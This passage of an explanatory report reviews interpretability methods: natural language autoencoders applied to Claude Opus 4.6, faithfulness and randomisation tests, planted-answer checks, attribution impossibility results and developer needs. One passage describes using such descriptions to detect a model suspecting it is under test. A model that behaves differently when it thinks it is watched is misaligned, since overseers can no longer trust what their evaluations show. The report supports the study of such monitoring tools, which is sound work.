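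The 60 to 80% figure calls for the same caution as the SAE figure, since Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs explained 71% of the variance but still missed most of the directions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore also tested whether a reader could recover known facts from the descriptions. Accuracy improved during training, though sometimes only a little. On one classification test, accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6's NLA rose from 83% to 86%.

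The researchers also edited descriptions to test whether the contents affected the model's behaviour. Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activations at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, ran both descriptions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference. The model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time, but the edit may only have made the word "mouse" more likely. In another experiment, they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of a prompt that rewarded even numbers. The model then gave more odd numbers, although the edit had not supplied that answer. This is better evidence, but the original behaviour was sensitive to small details and did not seem to occur in the public version of the model.

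### False claims in the explanations

The main weakness of NLAs is that their descriptions contain false statements. In the description of the couplet, the verbaliser quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Another description, for a passage on Korean history, mentioned a historical source that was not in the passage, although it did concern the right dynasty.

This second error is typical. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model extract claims from many descriptions and check them against the text. Claims about the general theme were correct more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were at least related to the subject. A claim was also more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but not consistently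 enough to test single claims this way. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, while the quality of the writing declined.

A description of a model's internal state can be checked against the text only if it makes a claim about the text. If a description suggests that the model suspects a test, there is no record of the model's beliefs to compare it with. The researchers instead rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to look more like real requests and observed whether the descriptions changed. In all eleven, signs of suspicion in the descriptions became less frequent or stayed the same. The descriptions therefore vary in the expected direction, but the frequency of these signs does not measure how strongly the model suspects a test.

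The verbaliser may also infer things that the activations do not contain, because it is a full language model and a few clues may be enough for it to write a plausible story. Probes and SAEs are simpler calculations with less capacity to add such content. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recommends reading descriptions for their themes and confirming important findings by other methods. Anthropic's researchers have confirmed findings using *attribution graphs*, which estimate how features affect one another and the output.

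Compute requirements also limit the method. Training an NLA for a model with 27 billion parameters took 16 processors a day and a half, not counting the warm start. Because the verbaliser generates hundreds of tokens about every token it examines, it is impractical to run on whole transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### Why Claude answered an English prompt in Russian

Despite these weaknesses, NLAs helped Anthropic solve a problem in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a message written entirely in English. The message mentioned vodka, which was an obvious possible explanation.

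The researchers ran the NLA on the conversation. The descriptions repeatedly suggested that the user's first language was Russian, not English. These references began before the word "vodka" appeared, so the word couldn't have caused them. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

They then examined five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, and counted how often the descriptions mentioned each language. In every case, the language of the answer appeared in the descriptions long before the model started writing. Mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero, so the verbaliser was not naming languages at random.

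The model seemed to search for signs of a user's "real" language and settle on one with very little evidence. The researchers considered whether a mistake in the fine-tuning data, the examples of good answers that developers use after the main training, could have taught it to do this. If someone had translated foreign prompts into English but left the answers in the original language, the examples would train a model to guess that language from faint traces in the English. The researchers searched the data and found such examples.

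This finding supports the explanation but does not prove it. The decisive test would be to retrain the model without the faulty examples and see whether the switching stops. Still, the NLA revealed a possible cause that nobody had thought to look for, which is what Peng and colleagues had hoped SAEs would do. To use a probe for Russian, someone would have had to suspect Russian first. A heat map over the prompt could have shown which words mattered, but not that the model was using them to guess the user's native language.

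## Testing whether an explanation matches the model

The faulty training examples gave Anthropic's researchers separate evidence for what the NLA had suggested, but most explanations lack such evidence. Du and colleagues say that when an explanation looks odd, it is extremely hard to tell whether the model is misbehaving or the explanation method has failed. They call measuring faithfulness an open problem.

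An explanation can look sensible and still be wrong about the model. Suppose a self-driving car's network recognises fire engines by the red doors of the fire station behind them. A heat map that highlights the ladder would be *plausible*, because most people would find it convincing, but it would be wrong about the network. A *faithful* map would highlight the doors, even though that would look like a mistake. Developers who choose a method by looking at its maps may well prefer the one with the plausible map, and then they won't learn that the car can't recognise a fire engine on a motorway.

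### Deleting what the explanation ranks highest

If an explanation is faithful, removing the features it ranks highest should change the output a lot. A *deletion curve* measures this:

1. Rank the features by their scores.
2. Replace the highest-ranked feature with its baseline value and record the output.
3. Replace the next feature as well, and continue until none is left.
4. Plot the outputs and measure the area under the curve. A smaller area is better, because the output should fall early.

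An *insertion curve* starts from the baseline and restores the features in the same order, so a larger area is better.

We are explaining applicant A's refusal, so −z can serve as the score. It falls from 0.5 to −0.5 by the time every feature has the average applicant's value.

| Order of replacement | Start | One replaced | Two replaced | All replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payment, income, debt ratio | 0.5 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.5 |
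| Income, debt ratio, late payment | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.5 |

The order that starts with the late payment does best on the test, which matches the attribution scores for this baseline. But if the tester uses the average approved applicant's values as the baseline instead, the order that starts with income does best. The test therefore can't show which baseline is right.

For text, researchers often use two simpler measures. *Comprehensiveness* is how much the model's answer changes when they remove the highest-ranked words, and *sufficiency* is how much it changes when they keep only those words. A faithful explanation should produce a large change in the first case and a small one in the second. But comprehensiveness, like occlusion, can fail when features are redundant. An explanation that includes only one of two interchangeable features will score zero.

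The more general problem is that deletion, like shuffling, creates inputs unlike the training data. The output may fall because a photograph with grey holes is unlike those the model was trained on, whatever the missing parts contained. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to both text measures in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, and add that neither measure compares the explanation with a known correct answer.

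One remedy is to remove the highest-ranked features from the data, train a new model, and measure how much accuracy it loses. Because the new model is trained on inputs with gaps, it doesn't lose accuracy just because the gaps are unfamiliar. But it may also have learned to use features that the old model ignored, so the result reflects the data as much as it reflects the original model. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, point out that people often use post-hoc explanations on models they have no access to, which they can't retrain.

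### Randomising the model

Another kind of test alters the model instead of the input. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a heat map can help with debugging only if it depends on what the network has learned. They computed a map for a trained network, then replaced its weights with random numbers one layer at a time, starting with the last layer, until nothing the network had learned was left. After each replacement, they recomputed the map and compared it with the original.

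Their largest network classified photographs, and they randomised it in 17 stages. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed as more of the network was randomised. Maps from *guided backpropagation*, a variant that sets negative gradients to zero during the backward pass, stayed nearly the same even when every weight was random. A method that combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM failed in the same way.

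Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. After several stages of randomisation, a person could still make out the photographed bird in the map, and the rank correlation with the original map stayed high if the researchers ignored whether scores were positive or negative. With the signs included, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. The bird remains visible because integrated gradients multiply the gradients by each pixel's difference from the baseline, so the photograph shows through even when the gradients are meaningless.

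In a companion test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, yet its integrated-gradients maps for handwritten digits showed the digit clearly enough that an analyst could have taken them for genuine. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of a model trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If its explanations are the same as those for a model trained on the real diagnoses, they do not explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

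They also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no model or training. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to that output, partly because of the architecture of image networks. In a network with one layer of small filters, the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby units are active. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform area and changes at an edge, so the map shows outlines even if the filters are random. A person who sees the outline of a bird may take it as evidence that the network recognised the bird.

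*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes how much failing the randomisation test proves, showing that the outcome depends on the images. Its experiments used pictures that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps for the trained network clearly differed from those for a random network, so it passed the test, as plain gradients did. A possible explanation is that in a picture with one prominent object, trained and random networks produce similar maps because there is little else to highlight.

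Passing is also weak evidence. A program that used a network's weights to generate random static would pass, since new weights would produce new static. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the layer-by-layer test to its own image classifier, found low correlations, and took them to suggest that the model really uses the highlighted regions. But the test supports only the conclusion that the maps depend on the weights.

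### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

Researchers have since extended randomisation to methods that examine activations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found areas of the salmon's brain that appeared to respond to human emotions, because the researchers had tested many areas without correcting for chance.

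The paper reproduces the effect with BERT, a language model, after replacing all its weights with random numbers. A probe using the activations for 300 sentences from film reviews predicted better than chance whether a review was positive. A random network still turns each word into a different set of numbers, so a probe can learn to detect words such as "awful" even though the network has learned nothing about opinions.

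Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did the same for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They trained SAEs on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights, then computed label scores for 100 features from each SAE. In many settings, especially with larger models, the scores for random and trained models were similar. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh noise in place of every token, and the scores fell almost to chance. The SAEs of random models had therefore found real structure, but it may have come from the text and passed through the random layers.

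Heap and colleagues did find that features in later layers of trained models responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of abstract concepts, while those in random models stayed tied to one token or a few. A feature that responds only to the word "bridge" is easy to label, so the usual label score is high for the features that reveal least about what the model has learned.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends analysing each trained network and a randomised copy by the same method, and accepting a finding only if it is clearly stronger in the trained network. In the paper's probing experiments, this test eliminated some false discoveries and substantially reduced the remaining effects. Researchers can also randomise a single block or use a partly trained copy to help show where and when the network learned something.

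The paper calls this a low bar, because several incompatible explanations may fit a trained network equally well. A network can also contain redundant pathways, each enough to produce the behaviour, so switching off one changes nothing, as with the either-enough rule. Even experiments on a network's internals, which Barez and colleagues place at the causal end of their spectrum, can therefore miss a component the network uses.

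### Planting a known answer

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by building a case in which they know the right explanation:

1. Stamp a small mark on every training photograph of a fire engine.
2. Train the network.
3. Add the mark to photographs of other things. If the network calls them fire engines, it relies on the mark.
4. Run the explanation method and see whether it ranks the mark highest.

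The third step is essential because the network may also have learned to recognise fire engines, in which case it may not need the mark. Other tests of this kind use the pictures with several objects and the artificial activations that Korznikov and colleagues built from 3,200 known directions. In the simplest version of their experiment, every direction was equally common. One SAE design recovered 99.9% of the directions. Another recovered only three directions but still reproduced about 67% of the variance in the activations.

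Sun and colleagues applied the idea to language models by planting the answer in the prompt. For example, a model might have learned that the football club Newport County is based in Newport. The researchers add a passage saying its headquarters are in Ankara. If the model answers "Ankara", it must have used the passage, and if it answers "Newport", it used what it learned in training. If the researchers add two passages that name different cities, the answer also shows which passage the model used.

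The researchers tested four methods on five open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters: occlusion, integrated gradients, attention weights from one part of the last layer, and their own method, MechLight. MechLight finds the attention component that most favours the model's answer over the rival answer, and uses that component's weights as scores. The researchers then measured how much the five highest scores reduced a reader's uncertainty about whether the answer came from the passage or from memory. When the passage contradicted the model's memory, occlusion typically removed about 20% of the uncertainty, MechLight about 17%, and the other two about 9%.

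Integrated gradients and attention did poorly, which surprised Sun and colleagues because both had scored well on the usual faithfulness measures. MechLight was the best overall, but it requires both candidate answers in advance. Every method got worse as the passages got longer. With two long passages, occlusion and integrated gradients tended to favour the later one and the attention-based methods the earlier one, whichever the model had used. Someone who uses highlights to check which document a chatbot relied on could therefore identify the wrong one because of its position.

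A planted answer is usually simpler than a real fault, because it is in one place and the researchers know what it looks like. A method that finds a stamped mark may still miss a sepia tint or the absence of something.

### When methods disagree

Without a known answer, developers often run several methods and hope that they agree. Of the 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 21 had often found that they didn't. The interviewees cared about which features came top, in what order and in which direction, but not about the exact scores, since LIME and SHAP use different scales. The researchers turned these concerns into six measures, of which the simplest is

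feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

If one explanation lists income, debt ratio and late payments, and another lists income, late payments and age, their agreement is 2/3. Stricter versions count a shared feature only if it has the same rank, the same sign or both.

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods on several kinds of data. On records of criminal defendants, agreement about which features belonged in the top five was among the higher results, but there were only seven features, so two random rankings would share 71% of their top five on average. On news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. On photographs, the rank correlation between LIME and Kernel SHAP was 0.90 when they scored patches, while the correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001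 when they scored single pixels.

On the tabular data, plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed with the gradient multiplied by the input. Methods from different pairs disagreed strongly, because both methods in the second pair multiply by the input and those in the first don't. Two methods can therefore disagree without either being unfaithful, and they may agree only because their formulas are similar.

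*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models so that different explanation methods agree about them. This spares users conflicting rankings, but someone still has to test whether the shared ranking is faithful to the model. People can also deliberately make a biased model's explanations look innocuous.

### What attribution scores provably cannot tell a user

SHAP and integrated gradients are commonly used to predict how a model's output would change if a feature changed. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that both methods can be no better than guessing at this. As an example of this use, they cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on a measure of patient survival.

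The theorem applies to every attribution method with two properties:

- **Complete:** the scores add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline.
- **Linear:** if a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

It also requires that the feature can vary continuously around the input, with some baseline values outside the range the user is asking about. The set of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour within that range with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks meet this second condition, but linear models do not.

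Three hypothetical models that use only income show why the theorem holds. The applicant earns 60,000, the baseline is 40,000, and the user wants to know what happens at incomes between 50,000 and 70,000.

| Income (thousands) | 40 (baseline) | 50 | 60 (applicant) | 70 | Score for income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | +1 |
| Model 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | +1 |
| Model 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | −2 |

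Completeness requires the score to equal the output at 60 minus the output at 40. Models 1 and 2 therefore get the same score, although a raise would help the applicant under Model 1 and hurt them under Model 2. Models 1 and 3 behave identically throughout the range in question but get opposite scores.

Any rule for turning scores into advice must treat Models 1 and 2 alike. If the rule recommends a raise 80% of the time, it is right 80% of the time for Model 1 and 20% for Model 2. The two rates add up to 100%, as they would for a coin toss. The theorem states this as

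specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a behaviour when the model has it, and specificity is the chance of ruling it out when the model doesn't. Each is the lowest such chance across the possible models.

The general proof works the same way. Bilodeau and colleagues take any behaviour near the input and any score, and construct a model that has both. The model can depend on one feature alone, and linearity then ensures that the unused features don't affect the score. They give the model the chosen behaviour near the input, then adjust it far from the input until the average over the baseline produces the chosen score.

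A worst-case theorem may not describe the networks people actually train, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They tested whether the scores could be used to tell which direction of change in a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did well on images. The image results are less damaging because the researchers treated every pixel as a separate feature, and people seldom ask what one pixel does.

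The theorem doesn't make the scores wrong as a division of the difference between an output and its baseline. It also leaves several ways to predict the effect of a change. For a linear model, all the methods the researchers tested give the right answer. For a small enough change to any smooth model, the gradient does. For larger changes, a developer can simply change the feature and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues show that n runs at random points will detect a real effect with probability

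1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

where δ is how far the feature may move, ε is the smallest change in output that matters, and L is the fastest rate at which the output can change. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs give a 92% chance, with no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, and for ten features the researchers put it at roughly 20,000.

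*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that giving each feature its own score can fail even for very simple functions if one group of features is correlated. It proposes scoring groups of features together instead.

### Three levels of evaluation

A faithful explanation may still be useless to its reader. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguishes three levels at which researchers can evaluate explanations.

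| Level | Who takes part | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Experts doing the real task | Doctors diagnose patients with and without the explanations |
| Human-grounded | Lay people doing a simplified task | Participants read an explanation and predict the model's output |
| Functionally grounded | Nobody | A program computes a proxy, such as the number of features in a model |

Testing explanations on the real task gives the strongest evidence, but experts' time is expensive. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that such an experiment should also compare the model's explanations with ones written by people. Simplified tasks are cheaper and suit general questions, such as which kind of explanation people understand best when they have little time. Participants might also have to say what change to an input would produce a different output, or choose the better of two explanations. Choosing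 between explanations measures plausibility, so the ladder map would probably beat the door map.

Proxies are suitable when a method is too new to test on people, or when earlier human experiments have already validated the kind of model being used. Deletion curves, randomisation tests and planted answers are all proxies. An improvement in a proxy matters only if the proxy predicts how well people use the explanations. In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim listed the choice of proxies for real applications as an open problem.

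Few papers on explainability at leading machine learning conferences include a study with users. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to classify 617 such papers from three conferences in 2023 and 2024. Some 77% proposed a new method and 56% claimed to test faithfulness, but only 11% included a user study. These figures are approximate, since the language model's answers matched the researchers' own on 88% of the 25 they checked. The count left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

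## The questions developers ask and the answers they get

When researchers test explanations without users, they have to guess what users want to know. Du and colleagues criticised researchers in 2018 for designing explanations by intuition instead of starting from end users' needs. But they thought the usual format, a list with one score per feature, would satisfy developers and researchers, who can analyse the scores statistically to debug a model. They expected the same list to overwhelm lay users, because it covers the full logic of a decision and much of it is redundant.

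For lay users, they recommended contrastive explanations, which show why one outcome occurred instead of another. They also recommended giving only the main reasons, fitting the explanation to the person who asks, and preferring reasons that agree with what people already know.

Du and colleagues cite no study of developers to support this division, and their own examples raise doubts about it. The self-driving car's developers want to know why it kept going when it should have braked, a question about two outcomes. When looking for faults, developers may also need the explanations that lay users find least credible. In the mortgage example, the main reasons for a refusal are that the applicant is single and left education after high school. Du and colleagues say people would trust this explanation less than one based on credit history and income, but that it may accurately describe a model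 that relies on the wrong evidence.

### A bank of questions

Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, treated explanations as answers and worked out which questions the existing techniques could address. They combined a review of the techniques with earlier lists of questions people ask about software, and arrived at nine types. The invented lender's model can illustrate them:

- **How:** How does the model make decisions in general?
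- **Why:** Why did it refuse applicant A?
- **Why not:** Why didn't it approve A?
- **What if:** What would it decide if A earned 50,000? (It would just approve the loan.)
- **How to be that:** What is the least A would have to change to get the loan? (An extra 10,000 of income would be enough, and so would a debt ratio 10 points lower.)
- **How to still be this:** How much could neighbour B's income fall without B losing the loan? (It could fall by 10,000.)
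- **Input:** What data did the lender train the model on?
- **Output:** What does the score mean, and how should staff use it?
- **Performance:** How often is the model wrong?

When a model has only two possible decisions, asking why it made one is much the same as asking why it didn't make the other. But a self-driving car can brake, steer or carry on, and the reason it didn't brake may differ from the reason it didn't steer.

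Liao, Gruen and Miller then interviewed 20 designers and other practitioners at IBM about what users of their products wanted to know. The interviews produced 170 user questions, of which 124 fitted the nine types. Another 22 were too specific to one product to be useful elsewhere. The remaining 24 included questions about how a system would change over time, what a term meant, and what other users had experienced.

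Questions about a particular decision came up for every product, and the designers often ranked them as the most important. Users tended to ask them after something unexpected happened, so Liao and colleagues interpreted many of them as questions about why the expected result had not occurred. The designers said the available tools could answer "why" but not "why not". One designer, who worked on a tool for managing sales stock, complained that LIME could attribute poor predicted sales to a boot cut, "but would it be different if it was a skinny cut?" Anyone with access to the model could find out by changing the cut and running the model again, but a reader can't do that with a fixed list of scores.

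"What if" and the two "how to be" questions ranked low, and the designers recalled only three user questions of these types. This may reflect what products offered at the time, since people may not ask for a kind of explanation they have never seen. When several designers considered such features, they thought the features would be useful, and they said data scientists already debug models this way. One designer, who worked on a tool that customers used to train their own models, thought that changing an input and watching the output could help customers find errors in the training data. This is some evidence that developers want answers about alternatives too.

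The researchers put "why" and "why not" on one card to save time, so the rankings can't show how much more people want "why not" than "why". They put the three hypothetical questions together on another card. The interviewees all worked for the same company. None were end users, and most weren't developers.

*Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) describes interviews with nine doctors and research nurses about a planned system for predicting which patients would have a medical emergency. They asked 54 questions, 12 of which came from one participant who had a lot of experience with AI. She wanted to know why a patient was at risk, what she could change in the patient's care, and what had happened to similar patients whose care had failed. She also asked why the team had chosen that model. Participants' experience with AI affected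 how many questions they asked and how varied the questions were, so developers may well ask a wider range of questions than lay users.

The bank covers developers' questions less well. *Explaining the Road Not Taken* (2021) compared it with the kinds of explanation researchers produce for language software. Ten of the bank's questions, mostly about a system's limitations, usefulness and scope, could not be properly addressed by existing explanations. Probing matched no question in the bank, possibly because researchers developed it for AI practitioners. *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023) added 11 questions about the user interface and practical use, and found some of the original questions hard to tell apart. Researchers still use the bank. For example, *SimXAI* (2026) used several of its categories to choose questions for a user study of conversational explanations.

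### What developers ask on forums

Programmers' forums give more direct evidence about developers. For *Exploring the black box*, Sayyadnejad, Asgari and colleagues (2025) collected 999 questions about explainability, posted up to 2023 on Stack Overflow and two related sites for artificial intelligence and data science. They found the questions by searching for 17 tags, the labels users attach to their posts. A program then sorted the questions into ten topics by the words they contained, and the researchers grouped the topics into six categories.

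Two of the researchers also read a sample of about 280 posts and classified each question by whether the developer wanted a method ("how"), the cause of unexpected behaviour ("why"), or information ("what"). The two researchers' agreement was 0.80 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Category | Share of all posts | "How" questions | "Why" questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting | 38.1% | 64.8% | 20.0% |
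| Feature interpretation | 20.2% | 57.1% | 26.8% |
| Visualisation | 14.3% | 67.5% | 32.5% |
| Model analysis | 13.8% | 61.5% | 12.8% |
| Concepts and applications | 7.1% | 25.0% | 20.0% |
| Data management | 6.4% | 66.7% | 5.6% |
| All | 100% | 60.1% | 21.4% |

Many developers were trying to get a tool to work. The two largest of the 40 subtopics were changing the appearance of plots and fixing errors while running a tool, each with 8.7% of the sample. Among posts tagged with an explanation package, 67% concerned SHAP and 15% concerned LIME.

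About a fifth of the questions were "why" questions, but not all of them were about why a model had made a decision. One user asked why LIME showed different probabilities from the classifier it was explaining. Based on the percentages in the table, the sample contained about 59 "why" questions, of which about 34 came under troubleshooting or visualisation. Many of the others were about how to interpret feature scores. One post was about a discrepancy between SHAP's result for a variable and XGBoost's built-in importance score.

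Overall, 72.7% of the questions had no accepted answer, meaning that the person asking had not marked any answer as solving the problem. Among the ten topics, the share was highest for interpreting neural networks, at 86.4%, and lowest for visualisation, at 60.8%. It reached 94.1% for the subtopic of incompatible software libraries, but that appears to be 16 of only 17 posts.

Sayyadnejad and colleagues conclude that explainability questions are harder than other machine learning questions. Earlier studies had found no accepted answer for 61% of general machine learning questions and 73% of questions about automated machine learning, so explainability questions are not unusual in how often they lack one. Waiting times differ more clearly, with accepted answers taking about 20 hours for explainability questions and between 4 and 7 hours in the other studies. The lack of an accepted answer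 is also weak evidence that nobody could help, because the question may have been unclear or the person who asked may never have come back to mark a good answer as accepted.

The researchers selected posts by tag, which limits what they can show about demand. Most of the 17 tags name a tool or technique, such as "shap", "lime", "saliency-map" and "feature-importances", and none refers to contrastive or counterfactual explanation. A developer who had not yet picked a tool and wanted to know why a model chose one class over another would probably not have used any of these tags.

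Forums are also a poor place for developers to ask about their own models. Strangers can explain an error message, but to find out why a self-driving car failed to detect a fire engine, they would need its network, recordings and training data, which its owner is unlikely to publish. The posts therefore show where developers get stuck with explanation software, but not much of what they wanted to learn from it.

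The posts also stop in 2023, before many developers were building *agents*, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions. *When Agents Fail* (2026) analysed 951 later forum posts about agents, but it studied bugs and excluded posts that contained only questions. According to *AgentStepper* (2026), much of an agent's behaviour emerges from the program's interactions with the language model and its surroundings rather than from its code. Developers therefore have to follow those interactions over time. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes debugging from an agent's *trajectory*, the record of its observations, reasoning and use of tools. It lists tracing a failure to a particular step as one of the main tasks, but the nine question types in the 2020 question bank do not include which step went wrong.

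### What people say about the explanations they use

Moshkovitz and colleagues asked researchers and practitioners about a recent project of theirs that used explainability methods. Nine of the 43 respondents had used only models that people can read directly, so the main results cover the other 34. Of those, 24 worked in academia and 6 in industry, which makes the survey a better guide to researchers than to developers at companies.

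Of the 34 respondents, 70.6% used feature attribution, 29.4% used concept-based explanations, and 26.5% used counterfactual explanations. The feature attribution users named 16 different techniques in total. Respondents more often chose a technique because it was easy to use (52.9%) or popular (47.1%) than because rigorous research supported it (29.4%).

Researchers' interests differ from developers'. Of the 617 conference papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues analysed, 31% were mainly about concept-based explanations, including sparse autoencoders, and 18% were about feature attribution. Most of the papers proposed new methods, but only 11% formally defined "explanation" or "interpretability".

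Of the 34 respondents, 15 (44.1%) said that explanations had helped significantly with their goals, and another 11 (32.4%) said they had helped moderately. But 15 respondents said they had not known how to check an explanation's quality, and the same number had struggled to understand the results or explain them to end users. So at least 7 of the 26 people who reported significant or moderate help did not know how to check quality. They may have been right that the explanations helped, but they had no reliable way to tell whether an explanation was faithful or merely convincing.

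Moshkovitz and colleagues caution that people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part. They also caution that earlier research found practitioners who were enthusiastic about explanations even when they misunderstood and misused them.

The survey supports part of the 2018 claim. Technical users rely on feature scores, and most say explanations help them. But the survey did not ask which questions they had used the scores to answer, and just over half of respondents were using explanations for debugging. About a quarter had used counterfactual explanations, so interest in alternative outcomes is not limited to lay users.

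From these results, Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that the field should put less effort into new methods and more into defining what an explanation is for, testing whether it works, and connecting it to a decision or a repair. They don't propose pausing work on new methods, and they don't criticize research that studies networks for scientific understanding. Their example of a clear goal is counterfactual explanation, which looks for the smallest change to an input that alters the prediction. Anyone can check a proposed change by running the model on the changed input.

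Moshkovitz and colleagues respond to the objection that many current methods are so flawed that researchers should drop them and try new ones before building any theory. They reply that by foundations they mean goals and tests for future methods, not theorems about current ones. Another objection is that quick, informal methods can help practitioners now. They agree, but expect careful groundwork to achieve more in the long run, a prediction their surveys can't test.

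The third objection is that methods came before theory in deep learning too, and the field did well. They answer that deep learning researchers could tell whether a new method worked by checking whether predictions became more accurate, while explainability has no comparable measure of progress. This is their strongest reply, but it is a better argument for improving measurement than for agreeing on definitions first. Researchers can start with a measurable task, as Google DeepMind's interpretability team advises, without settling what counts as an explanation.

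### Matching questions to techniques

To help designers and engineers choose, the 2021 guide by Liao and colleagues matches each type of question with techniques from existing software. The first nine rows of the table below follow the guide, with some simplification, and the table adds three questions from the other evidence. The Anchors method looks for a rule under which the prediction almost always stays the same. A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average prediction changes as one feature varies. Model cards and datasheets are standard documents that describe a model and its training data.

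| Question | Techniques that address it | What remains unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| How does the model decide in general? | Feature importance, a decision tree that copies the model | Where the copy and the model differ |
| Why this output? | LIME, SHAP, similar examples | Whether the scores are faithful, and which baseline fits the question |
| Why not that output? | Contrastive methods, typical examples of the other outcome | Which alternative the person has in mind |
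| What would change the output? | Counterfactual methods | Whether anyone can make the change, since nobody can become younger |
| What could change without affecting the output? | Anchors | What happens outside the rule |
| What if this feature were different? | Running the model again, partial dependence plots | Whether the altered input is realistic |
| How well does the model perform? | Accuracy, uncertainty estimates, model cards | Whether that is good enough for a particular use |
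| What data did it learn from? | Datasheets | Which examples led to a particular output |
| How should people use the output? | Model cards | How it fits in with their other tools and tasks |
| Is this explanation right? | Randomisation tests, planted answers | Whether this particular explanation is faithful, even if the method passes |
| Which step of an agent's run went wrong? | Recorded trajectories, step-by-step debuggers | Why the language model chose that step |
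| How will the system change over time? | None in the guide | The whole question |

A table like this helps only people who know which row they need. *Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI* (2026) argues that users can't reliably match their own question to a technique, and may get an explanation of something they didn't ask about. Developers know the techniques better but may not know what a user means by a question. Even among the 34 people Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed, 23.5% had not known which method to choose.

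Liao and colleagues point out an additional difficulty with "why not" questions, which is that the outcome a person expected is often not explicitly available to the model. A technique can't take that outcome into account unless the person names it. A doctor who is surprised by a risk score may have only a vague idea of what score would have been reasonable. The self-driving car's developers can name the outcome they expected, because they know the car should have braked.

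## Explaining why one outcome occurred and not another

Once the developers have said that the car should have braked, an explanation of why it didn't can leave out any factor that favoured braking as much as carrying on. The speed limit and the shape of the road may be such factors, even if they affected the car's decision to carry on.

Philosophers and psychologists studied such explanations long before machine learning researchers did. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) reviewed more than 250 of their publications and concluded that people ask why one event happened instead of another, even if they mention only one. The philosopher Peter Lipton called the event that happened the *fact* and the alternative the *foil*.

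The same answer can be good for one foil and useless for another. Miller gives the example of someone asking why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but not if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot is a reason to do either. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) gives an opposite example. "Elmo drank the water because he hates tea" makes sense if the foil is drinking tea, but not if the foil is drinking nothing.

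Lipton accounted for these examples by proposing that a contrastive explanation must cite a difference between the two cases, meaning a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the case of the foil. This often makes a contrastive explanation easier to give than a complete one. Miller describes an imaginary program that identifies arthropods. To explain why it labelled a picture "beetle" and not "spider", we can point out that the animal has six legs. Flies also have six legs, so this isn't enough to identify a beetle, but we can ignore the animal's wings and eyes unless someone asks about flies. Lipton added that the fact and the foil need largely similar histories, or there are too many differences to choose from.

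Some philosophers deny that every "why" question has a foil. Miller cites Van Bouwel and Weber, who argue that people ask about plain facts out of curiosity and ask contrastive questions when something surprises them. A developer looking for a fault is usually asking a contrastive question, because something has surprised them.

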